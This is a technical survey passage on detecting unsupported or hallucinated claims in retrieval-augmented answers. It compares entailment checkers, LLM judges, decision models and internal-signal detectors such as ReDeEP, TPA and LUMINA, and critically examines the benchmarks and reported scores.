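A prompted GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.4 on whole answers, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the same corpus scored 78.7. The best system, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 83.9. LettuceDetect can process 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor (GPU). However, unlike GPT-4 Turbo, it learned from the same annotators who labeled the test data, including their habit of letting small errors pass.

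Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), including two of LettuceDetect's developers, tested it on other kinds of text in *Beyond Document Grounding*. They built a benchmark from computer code, the output of programming tools, research papers and other structured documents, and planted small errors in correct answers, such as a single invented function name in an answer about code. LettuceDetect's F1 for marked characters fell to 0.17 on code. A new detector, based on a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.60 on code and 0.689 over the whole test set. The new detector's score for whole answers on RAGTruth was 81.8.

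Kovács and colleagues prompted two large general models as judges, one with 550 billion parameters, and neither scored above 0.22 on code. The new 2-billion-parameter detector was trained on thousands of errors planted in the same way as the test errors, so it had learned how narrowly to mark them. A judge that flags a whole line because of one wrong name finds the error but loses most of its precision. The scores are therefore not evidence that the smaller model understands code better. LettuceDetect's failure shows that a small detector can depend heavily on having been trained on the right kind of text.

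### RefChecker's comparison on Dolly

Hu, Ru and colleagues compared several checkers on the claims their annotators had labelled, including the 3,994 from Dolly's accurate-context set. The results were published in 2024, and the models are now outdated. The last row was calculated for comparison.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Mistral 7B's hidden states | 86.5 | 62.9 |
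| Mistral 7B, prompted with three examples | 84.5 | 44.1 |
| AlignScore | 84.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 | 80.2 | 57.8 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 77.3 | 51.1 |
| Claude 2 | 72.2 | 40.9 |
| Calling every claim supported | about 85 | about 31 |

Accuracy and macro-F1 differ because most of the claims are supported. People labelled 9% of the Dolly claims as not mentioned, and about 6% were contradicted, which leaves roughly 85% supported. A program that labels every claim as supported would be more accurate than GPT-4 or AlignScore but have a far lower macro-F1.

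Even a low error rate on the most common verdict can also lower macro-F1 considerably. For example, a checker might find 70% of the 368 claims that the context doesn't mention, but also label 5% of the supported claims "not mentioned". Those false alarms, about 170 of them, would lower accuracy by only four percentage points. But they would make up 40% of the claims labelled "not mentioned", and the checker's F1 for that verdict would be 0.65. The prompted Mistral model had high accuracy but low macro-F1, probably because it labelled nearly every claim as supported.

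Claude 2 correctly labelled only 16 of the 368 unmentioned claims. It labelled 187 as contradicted and 165 as supported, which Hu, Ru and colleagues attribute to its reliance on its own knowledge.

The winning checker feeds a claim and its context to Mistral 7B. A small classifier, trained on a few thousand entailment examples, then predicts the verdict from Mistral's internal activations rather than its written output. These activations come from the checker, not from the model that wrote the answer. The checker's lead over AlignScore is less secure than it looks in the table. Hu, Ru and colleagues tried six such classifiers, and the other five scored between 42 and 56 in macro-F1 on Dolly, all below AlignScore. On the noisy-context set, the winner scored 47.6 and GPT-4 scored 55.5. The winner may have done worse there because the classifiers had trained on paragraphs of under 100 tokens,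 while the retrieved documents could run to thousands.

### Small checkers in 2026

Entailment models still appeal to people who can't afford a large judge model or can't send their documents to one. Three 2026 studies test these models, but each has a weakness in its test data or comparisons.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. An entailment model, DeBERTa, had an AUC of 0.584, lower than the 0.688 achieved by asking the answering model to rate its own claims. On questions from Google searches, the entailment model's AUC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

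These figures provide little evidence about how well entailment models check answers against a supplied text. Two of the three question sets, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, test knowledge and reasoning and come with no passage. The hallucination rate also ranged from 2.5% on one set to 93% on another, so a pooled AUC partly measures whether a method can tell the question sets apart. Cherif reports that the entailment model's hallucination scores were nearly all close to 1, and attributes this to the model's tendency to classify fluent text as entailed. But Cherif defines the score as 1 minus the average entailment probability, so a score near 1 means that this probability was near 0, as it should be when a working entailment model has no relevant text to check against.

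Faujdar and Kadvani, whose chunking experiment appears above, ran all their detectors on a laptop without a GPU. Their best method combined the entailment score with a measure of the answer's similarity to the source. Before they introduced chunking, its AUC on HaluEval was 0.873 for question answering, 0.749 for dialogue and 0.574 for summaries. The entailment model alone scored 0.795, 0.713 and 0.567.

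The result for question answering is probably inflated. The combined method treats similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination, which makes sense only because HaluEval's planted answers are so long, and longer answers usually share more with the passage. It classified 80.3% of these answers correctly, but length alone would classify about 92% correctly. Penalising similarity to the source would be a bad way to check real answers, where copying from the text is usually safe.

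The entailment model processed about four answers per second on the laptop. With chunking, a summary would take roughly five seconds, which is acceptable for checking a batch overnight but slow for a chat system.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (August 2026) presents HallDetect, which checks each claim in an answer against chunks of the context of several sizes. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home computer, splits the answer into claims. The program then divides the context into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, giving at most 31 chunks, so that a single sentence or a whole section can serve as evidence. DeBERTa compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, which may come from a different chunk.

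In the bridge example, the claim about the fire would score 0.04 − 0.90 = −0.86. If any claim scores zero or below, HallDetect marks the whole answer as hallucinated. If all the scores are positive, it subtracts their geometric mean from 1, and the answer fails if the result is above 0.5. If the answer with "flood" has claim scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.04, the result is 0.67, so the answer fails, although it passed when we averaged the best support.

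This rule is erratic for claims that the context doesn't mention, because their scores are close to zero. If an answer has nine claims that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.04, the result is 0.31 and the answer passes. If the last claim scores −0.01 instead, the answer fails outright.

On a set of news summaries, HallDetect detected unfaithful summaries with an F1 of 0.734 to 0.771, depending on which language model extracted the claims. DeBERTa scored 0.638 when it compared the whole summary with the whole article. DeBERTa missed almost half of the unfaithful summaries, while HallDetect missed at most 4%. But HallDetect also flagged many faithful summaries, so its precision was 0.58 to 0.64. In the version of this dataset that Wang and colleagues used, 122 of 235 summaries are unfaithful, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of about 0.68.

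HallDetect did worse on summaries of conversations. Its best F1 there was 0.362 with a precision of 0.224, so more than three quarters of its flags were false alarms. Pronouns are one cause. If a claim or chunk says "she agreed to the plan" and the sentence that names her is elsewhere, the classifier may wrongly report a contradiction. On biomedical questions, simple similarity measures sometimes matched or outperformed HallDetect.

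The study did not test HallDetect against MiniCheck, the most similar small checker, and lists that comparison as the next experiment. It also changed two things at once when it compared HallDetect with plain DeBERTa, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from splitting the answer and how much from splitting the context.

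## Using a language model as the judge

A general language model can also check claims, without training for the task. The prompt contains the context, the answer or claim, and a definition of "unsupported", and the model returns a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Unlike most entailment models, it can usually read a long document in one piece, and it can explain its verdict.

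The prompt's definition of an unsupported claim settles many borderline cases. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) told their judges to flag an unsupported claim "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". Their prompt also said to accept reasonable inferences and to ignore omissions and refusals. Researchers who prefer to allow true additions could change one sentence of the prompt, whereas an entailment model would probably need new training data.

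### Polling and splitting

The simplest recipe is one direct question about the whole answer. ChainPoll, a method from the software company Galileo, asks the question several times:

1. Ask GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the answer contains a hallucination, with detailed instructions to reason step by step before giving a verdict.
2. Repeat this, typically five times.
3. Divide the number of "yes" verdicts by the number of runs.

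If four of the five runs flag the fire in the bridge example as unsupported, the answer scores 0.8. Repetition averages out random errors, but it doesn't help when the model misreads the context the same way every time.

*Chainpoll* reports results on two test sets that supply a text. COVID-QA has medical questions with four retrieved passages each, and DROP has questions that require a calculation from the passage, such as a subtraction. ChainPoll's AUC was 0.785 on COVID-QA and 0.794 on DROP. Replacing its detailed instruction to reason with an ordinary one lowered the AUC to 0.707 on COVID-QA and 0.537 on DROP, so nearly all of the method's advantage over guessing on DROP came from the wording of the prompt.

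Neither test set had human labels, though. GPT-4 alone labelled the COVID-QA answers, so the score partly measures how well one OpenAI model reproduces another's labels. GPT-4 had earlier disagreed with human annotators no more often than they disagreed with each other, but those prompts came without a source text. A DROP answer counted as hallucinated if it scored zero on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answer.

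RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, splits the answer first. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, use one prompt to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. A second prompt lists the statements beside the context and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no for each. The faithfulness score is

**F = |V| / |S|**

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge considers supported. The bridge answer has three statements, of which only the rebuilding in 1968 is supported, so F = 1/3. If the judge wrongly accepts the traffic figure as well, F doubles to 2/3. For a single answer this is the same calculation as FActScore's, with the retrieved passages as the source. The yes-or-no verdict doesn't separate contradicted statements from unmentioned ones.

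Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS matched their choice 95% of the time. The match rate was 72% when ChatGPT was asked to score faithfulness from 0 to 10, and 54% when it was asked to pick the better answer.

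This was an easy test for RAGAS. The events were too recent for ChatGPT to know about, so the answers written without the page must often have been largely invented, and real systems make much smaller errors. The 0-to-10 score also did somewhat worse because the researchers broke ties at random. *ragR* (2026), which brings the RAGAS scores to the programming language R, compares its judge with two human annotators on three document collections. The judge generally agreed with them but did worse at identifying unsupported statements, which is the main purpose of a faithfulness score.

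### Judging from memory

A judge model may have learned the answer to a question in training, and its verdict may then follow what it learned instead of the context. Hu, Ru and colleagues tried to prevent this in RefChecker with the instruction "Please DO NOT use your own knowledge for the judgement". It did not work for Claude 2. Of the 2,622 claims that people had labelled as not mentioned across the three test sets, Claude 2 labelled 1,830 as contradicted, 566 as supported and only 226 correctly.

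This matters less if a checker only has to separate supported claims from unsupported ones, because the 1,830 then count as correct and the error rate on these claims drops from 91% to 22%. The counts also don't prove that memory was the cause, since a judge could call a claim contradicted just because the context doesn't mention it.

In a second, more direct test of the explanation, GPT-4 Turbo replaced a claim's subject or object in the context with "####". If the bridge text reads "was rebuilt in #### after a flood", the verdict on the claim that this happened in 1968 should change to "not mentioned". These are the verdicts on masked claims from GPT-4's answers in the accurate-context setting.

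| Checker | Supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 62.5% | 26.4% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 35.9% | 10.9% | 53.2% |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 23.4% | 22.9% | 53.7% |

RoBERTa-NLI has little knowledge of the world, yet it labeled 23% of the claims as supported. Either some masks left evidence in the text, or the model labeled claims as supported without evidence. Claude 2's rate is so much higher that memory is the most likely explanation. The evidence that GPT-4 relied on memory is weaker here, but with retrieved documents it labeled 65.7% of masked claims as supported, against 8.6% for RoBERTa-NLI. Part of that gap may come from GPT-4's better reading, since a fact masked in one document could still appear in different words in another.

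### Whether newer judges still do it

Judge models differ widely in whether they follow the prompt over their own memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong one. If the wrong reference says that the bridge was rebuilt in 1978, the candidate "It was rebuilt in 1978" should pass, and "It was rebuilt in 1968" should fail. This tests whether answers match a reference, not whether a passage supports them, but both tasks require the judge to rely on the prompt rather than its memory.

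The table shows accuracy when the wrong reference came from another question with the same type of answer. SciQ's questions are about science, and PopQA's are mostly about people.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped | PopQA, original | PopQA, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
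| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Half of the candidates match the reference, so guessing would score 50%. A judge that relied entirely on its memory would score close to zero after the reference was swapped. In most of the errors, the judge rejected a candidate that matched the swapped reference. When Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that matched the judge's memory, the drop in score almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the errors come from the conflict with memory and not from general difficulty with the task.

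Random swaps can produce absurd references, such as the name of someone who isn't a footballer for a question about a goalkeeper, and a judge might reasonably treat them as mistakes. Accuracy dropped less when the wrong references were plausible, but GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

GPT-5's largest drop in the published comparison was 2.8 points, which does not support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that all the judges are substantially vulnerable. For the vulnerable judges, asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and writing more detailed instructions did not solve the problem, and larger models were not reliably better. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost far fewer points than the ordinary version. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help more than asking for reasoning in the prompt, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

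*Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge in cases where it disagreed with human annotators, and suggests that this bias may be stronger in frontier models such as GPT-5.2. It bases that prediction on GPT-5.2's behaviour on other tasks with conflicting information, not on a test of GPT-5.2 as a judge, and the direct test of GPT-5 suggests the opposite.

### GPT-6 Sol and five decision models

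The October 2026 study by Liu, Xue and colleagues tests more recent judges on whether the given text actually supports an answer. It compares GPT-6 Sol, a general model, with five decision models. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing any text, which makes it quick and cheap to run.

Part of the test used the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set and their original human labels, which mark 943 of the answers as containing a hallucination. Each judge received the whole answer at once. "Missed" is the share of hallucinated answers that a judge passed, and "false alarms" is the share of sound answers that it flagged.

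| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Missed | False alarms | Cost of the test | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31% | 3% | $0.09 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 6% | 29% | $10.97 | 2.00 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 21% | 14% | $0.22 | 0.28 |
| d1 | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 | 0.32 |
| Clef | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 | 0.26 |

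The top three are tied on balanced accuracy but would suit different jobs. About 92% of the answers that Perplexity Decider flagged were hallucinated according to the labels, compared with 64% for GPT-6 Sol. But Perplexity Decider caught only 57% of the answers with a single marked error, while GPT-6 Sol caught 91%. An editor who will read every flagged answer anyway would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol.

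GPT-6 Sol may also raise fewer false alarms than the table suggests. It flagged about 500 answers that the original annotators had passed, but Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth and found hallucinations in 676 answers that had no marks before. If many of the 500 are among those 676, GPT-6 Sol is the better judge by a clear margin and Perplexity Decider misses far more than 31%. Liu and colleagues didn't score the judges against the new labels, so the tie at the top of the table is uncertain.

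The probabilities are only moderately useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. On average across five kinds of hallucination, including factual and logical errors, GPT-6 Sol assigned at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Most of the decision models were less overconfident.

Even a rough confidence score can help decide which answers to judge again. The best arrangement on RAGTruth passed Perplexity Decider's least confident verdicts to Jev, which raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, two points above GPT-6 Sol, at a few per cent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Liu and colleagues chose the share of verdicts to pass on using the same answers they measured accuracy on, but choosing it on separate answers lowered balanced accuracy by at most half a point. A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the best single one, because the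 two weaker models could outvote it.

### Locating, correcting and tracing errors

Locating an error in an answer is more useful than only detecting that there is one. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) introduced HALUCHECK, a benchmark that tests both abilities with about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered examples in English and Chinese. For its text part, language models inserted errors into Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, and the judge has to find them without a source. A model that does well on this part is relying on its own knowledge of the world, which it would have to set aside when judging whether an answer is faithful to a given text.

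The agent part tests something closer to faithfulness. Its examples are records of a model working through a task with tools, and the planted errors include false premises in the plan, wrong inputs to a tool and misread results. For example, a search tool might return "rebuilt in 1968" and the agent might continue with 1986. The judge has to detect the error and identify the first wrong step. These are some of the scores, in per cent, for the 14 models tested.

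| Judge | Text: detection | Text: location (F1) | Text: correction | Agent: detection, English | Agent: first faulty step, English | Agent: detection, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 86.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 47.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.8 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
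| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 23.7 | 21.1 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 49.9 |

The text columns show results for English. Detection scores give half a point for "uncertain", and the correction score covers only errors that the model had located. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on about 63% of the texts and answered "uncertain" on another 16%. It did worse at locating the errors, with a score of 43.

On Chinese agent runs, nearly every model scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing. DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese companies, so the language is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The researchers built the sets for the two languages from separate sources, so the Chinese runs may be harder or have noisier labels.

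Fine-tuning two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 of the benchmark's pairs improved their scores on the remaining data. On outside benchmarks, the tuned models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent runs. They had probably learned what this benchmark's planted errors look like. Web search helped with the factual texts, but it would be unsuitable for judging faithfulness because it adds evidence the answering model never had.

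### Favouring their own family

Many studies use a model from one company to judge answers from several, so a judge that prefers its own style could change the ranking. Higher scores for its own answers don't prove bias, because those answers may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by having people rate the same answers. They fitted this formula to the scores:

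**judge's score = constant + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers**

The constant varies with the judge and the quality being rated, which allows for judges that are strict or lenient with all models. In one illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the bonus for a judge's own answers is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge rates its own at 0.65 and the other at 0.40.

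Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and one another's answers on six qualities, including faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores than expected from the human ratings to their own answers and to those of other models from the same company. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than expected.

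The bias may be smaller than the formula suggests. The human ratings were noisy, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. If the raters missed a real difference in quality, the formula would count it as favouritism. This could affect the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest of the nine models. The main result also pools all six qualities, so it doesn't show how biased a judge would be on a narrow question such as whether a passage gives a date. All nine models are now old. The risk is still plausible enough that a comparison of different companies' models shouldn't rely on one company's judge. The benchmark FACTS Grounding uses a panel of judges from different companies for this reason.

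Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes. On RAGTruth, Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on 4% of the answers. Given their separate error rates, this overlap would be about 3% if their mistakes were unrelated. The two figures are close, so each judge could correct many of the other's errors.

### Cost, version changes and circular labels

GPT-6 Sol cost about 0.4 cents per answer in the RAGTruth test, which is negligible for a benchmark of a few thousand answers. A service that checks a million answers a day would pay about $4,100 daily for GPT-6 Sol or $34 for Perplexity Decider, and polling the judge five times or judging each claim separately would multiply either bill. A small entailment model on the service's own hardware may still be the better choice if it has been tested on similar documents.

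A judge can also change or become unavailable between two measurements. Liu and colleagues could record a version number for only two of their six models. For the other four, the logs contain a general name such as "GPT-6 Sol", which the provider could later give to a different model. In 2023, Friel and Sanyal wanted to compare ChainPoll with an earlier judging method, but OpenAI had deprecated the model that method used, so they had to substitute another. A team that tracks faithfulness over several months should keep a fixed set of human-labelled answers and run the judge on it each time. Otherwise the team can't tell whether its system improved or the judge became more lenient.

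Circular labels are harder to detect because they make the results look better. If GPT-4 labels a test set and wrongly accepts "a common route" as a paraphrase, a judge that makes the same mistake is marked correct, and one that catches the error is marked wrong. Because GPT-4 labelled *RAGBench*, a high score on it may reflect agreement with GPT-4 as much as accuracy. People could check a random sample of the labels to find out how often this happens, but the sample has to include answers that the labelling model passed, since errors that both models miss will be among those.

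## Detecting unsupported answers from the model's internal signals

Some detectors use the numbers that a language model computes as it processes an answer. Suppose a model says a bridge was rebuilt in 1968. It may have taken the year from the supplied context or recalled it from training. The answer is the same either way, but the numbers computed inside the model should differ depending on whether it relied more on memory or on the context.

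Such a trace would show where an answer came from, which is not quite the same as whether the context supports it. If a model recalls a year from memory and the context gives the same year, the answer is still supported. A model can also use the right passage but misread it, which produces an unsupported answer that didn't come from memory. The approach works only to the extent that unsupported claims come from memory.

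### How a transformer builds a prediction

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of that model's 32 layers adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token.

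Each layer has two parts that add to the total:

- **Attention heads** move information between tokens. When the model is about to write the year after "rebuilt in", a head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of their information. One head might put most of its weight on "1968" in the context. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in all. Some are copying heads, which tend to make the model repeat the tokens they attend to.
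- **The feed-forward layer** works on each token's vector separately. Earlier research suggests that it stores much of what the model learned in training.

The division between context and memory is only approximate. A feed-forward layer's input includes what the attention heads have just added, so its output depends on the context too.

The detectors also use a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's final conversion step to the residual stream partway through the network, which shows the next token the model would predict if it stopped there.

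### ReDeEP's two scores

ReDeEP, the detector that Sun and colleagues tested on RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), calculates one score for use of the context and another for use of memory. The **external context score** takes three steps for each generated token and each head:

1. Find the 10% of context tokens that get the most weight from the head.
2. Average their vectors from the last layer.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between that average and the generated token's own last-layer vector. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

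If a head attends to "flood", the score is high when the model writes "flood" and should be lower when it writes "fire". A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong place, or that it attended to the right place but the model wrote something else.

The **parametric knowledge score** measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The logit lens gives one set of probabilities before the layer and another after it. These numbers are invented:

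| Next word | "flood" | "fire" | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After the layer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

ReDeEP compares the two rows, P and Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

**JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)**

M is the average of the two rows, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result here is 0.09, on a scale from 0 for identical rows to 0.69 for rows with no overlap.

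The divergence would also be 0.09 if the layer had moved the prediction from "fire" to "flood". ReDeEP treats every change a feed-forward layer makes as coming from the model's memory, so a layer that corrected the prediction to match the context would count as evidence of hallucination.

To score an answer, ReDeEP averages both scores over its tokens and combines them:

**hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores over selected feed-forward layers) − β × (sum of external context scores over selected heads)**

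The weights α and β are positive, so a high score means heavy use of memory and little use of the context.

A faster version uses attention to match each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the context, and a separate embedding model then measures how similar the two chunks are. This version was usually more accurate than the slower one, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about what happens inside Llama, because its context score is largely an ordinary text comparison in which attention only selects the chunk to compare.

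### The evidence from Llama 2 7B

Sun and colleagues looked for these patterns in Llama 2 7B Chat's answers from RAGTruth's training set. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average external context score was higher on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher on hallucinated answers. Heads with a larger gap in external context score between truthful and hallucinated answers tended to behave more like copying heads (correlation of 0.41).

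The figure of 1,006 is weaker evidence than it seems because the heads' scores are not independent. They all use the same vector for the generated token, and many heads attend to overlapping parts of the context. The comparison also pools RAGTruth's three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated far more often in data-to-text writing than in summaries, and the context for data-to-text is a structured record full of field names. If prose resembles such records less than it resembles a news article, that alone would lower most heads' scores on hallucinated answers.

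To test for causes, the researchers replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise, and compared this with doing the same to other heads in those layers. Separately, they multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers most related to hallucination by ten, and compared this with doing the same to neighbouring layers. In both tests, changing the suspected parts lowered the probability that the model gave to truthful answers more than changing the comparison parts did.

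These tests show that the selected parts matter for producing truthful answers, but not that the same parts cause hallucinations, because the researchers measured the effect only on answers that were already truthful. Breaking a model's copying heads would make it worse at reproducing a text.

A better test is to adjust those parts during generation and see whether errors disappear. Sun and colleagues tried this with a method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the ordinary ones and judged AARF's more truthful to some extent. However, the prompt labelled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline" and put AARF's first, so the labels or the order could have biased the result.

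### The right passage, lost on the way

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues examined answers in which Llama 2 7B had hallucinated. They found the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty words, then asked GPT-4o whether that passage could show the conflict between the answer and the text. GPT-4o said yes in 77.5% of cases. If its judgments are right, the attention heads had usually attended to the relevant passage, and the model lost the information later. The researchers suggest that other heads, which suppress copying, may be responsible.

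The percentage is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often a randomly chosen passage would be the right one. If a document splits into only three or four passages, that would happen often. The test also suits answers that contradict the context better than answers that add to it. If an answer includes a made-up traffic figure that isn't in the context, there is no right passage to attend to.

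Sun and colleagues then looked at questions that the model could answer correctly without documents. The model's truthful answers to these questions had higher context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than hallucinated answers. The lower parametric knowledge scores are a little odd for a measure of memory, since memory would have been most useful on these questions. But all the answers in the first group were truthful, so the result may only repeat the earlier difference between truthful and hallucinated answers. A better test of what the score measures would have been to compare truthful answers to questions the model could answer without documents with truthful answers to questions it couldn't.

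The settings for the chunk version also vary a great deal. Sun and colleagues fixed α at 1 but chose the number of heads, the number of feed-forward layers and the weight β separately for each model and dataset.

| Model | Data | Heads | Feed-forward layers | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly (AC) | 7 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 9 | 3 | 1.8 |
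| Llama 2 13B | Dolly (AC) | 11 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | RAGTruth | 2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly (AC) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

For Llama 2 13B, the weight on the context score is nine times as large on one dataset as on the other. Some of this difference is probably noise from tuning on a small set. But if a few fixed parts of the network caused hallucinations, we would expect the same model to have more similar settings across datasets. In the token version, Llama 3 8B used 30 of its 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth and only one on Dolly (AC), which does not fit well with the idea that a small group of late layers adds too much memorized knowledge.

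### TPA and seven sources of probability

Memory and context are not the only inputs to a prediction. The question and the words already written also contribute, and Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, divide the probability of each generated token among seven sources. Their method reads off the token's probability from the residual stream before and after each component, in a similar way to the logit lens, and credits the component with the difference. For a token *y*, the formula is

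**P(y) = ΔP(initial) + ΔP(LN) + Σₗ [ΔPₗ(FFN) + ΔPₗ(query) + ΔPₗ(context) + ΔPₗ(past) + ΔPₗ(self)]**

The sum Σₗ runs over the layers. "Initial" is the probability before the first layer, and "LN" is the change made by the final normalisation, which rescales the vector just before the model's output. "FFN" is the feed-forward layer. The other four terms divide the contribution of attention. Of these, "query" is the user's question, "past" is the earlier part of the answer, and "self" is the latest token.

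Suppose the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.90. The contributions might be as follows.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Supplied context | 0.35 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.30 |
| Final normalisation | 0.10 |
| Earlier answer | 0.08 |
| Question | 0.04 |
| Latest token | 0.03 |
| Initial embedding | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.90 |

Each component's contribution is the difference between two successive readings, so the readings in between cancel out and the contributions always add up exactly to the final probability. The exact total therefore doesn't show that each contribution is right.

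TPA divides a layer's attention contribution among its heads with a softmax, which gives every head a share of the same sign. If one head raises the score of "1968" by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the first gets 88% of the credit and the second still gets 12%. TPA then divides each head's share among the sources according to the head's attention weights.

A large feed-forward share is normal for a word like "of" but more suspicious for a name or number. Lu and colleagues therefore average the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numerals. This gives 126 numbers per answer, which they feed to a set of decision-tree classifiers trained on labelled answers. Grouping by part of speech improved F1 by 1.8 to 4.6 points on RAGTruth compared with averaging over all words.

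The classifiers often relied on plausible patterns. With both Llama 2 models, for example, a small contribution from the context to nouns pointed to a hallucination. With Llama 3 8B, the most informative feature was the context's contribution to prepositions. It is harder to explain why a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals pointed to a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but to a sound answer in Llama 2 13B.

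Lu and colleagues conclude that the larger model may use normalisation differently and that a detector has to learn each model's signals. This is sensible advice for building a detector, but it also means that a feature can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows why. The reversal between two models from the same family makes it unlikely that this feature reflects a general mechanism.

### Changing the documents

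Changing the context is a more direct way to test whether a model uses it. *LUMINA* runs the same answer through the model with the real documents and again with random ones, then compares the predicted probabilities at each token. If the prediction after "rebuilt in" hardly changes when an article about cooking replaces the one about the bridge, the model was probably not using the bridge article.

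The comparison accounts for how similar the predicted words are. With the paper's default settings, the distance is half the squared distance between the average token embeddings under the two sets of documents, with each embedding scaled to the same length. Suppose the probability of "flood" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the lost 0.6 goes to one other word. If that word's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that of "flood", the distance is 0.18. If the similarity is 0.9, as it might be for "flooding", the distance is 0.04.

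For memory, LUMINA measures how late in the network the prediction settles:

**memory score = Σₗ l × (1 − pₗ/p) / Σₗ (l / Hₗ)**

Here *l* is the layer number, *p* is the final probability of the most likely next token, *pₗ* is that token's probability after layer *l*, and *Hₗ* is the uncertainty of the prediction at that layer. The ratio *pₗ/p* cannot exceed 1. In a five-layer network with a final probability of 0.8, the numerator is 0.5 if the probabilities after the first four layers are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and 7.25 if they are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The hallucination score gives equal weight to high memory use and low context use, and it does not require selecting heads or layers.

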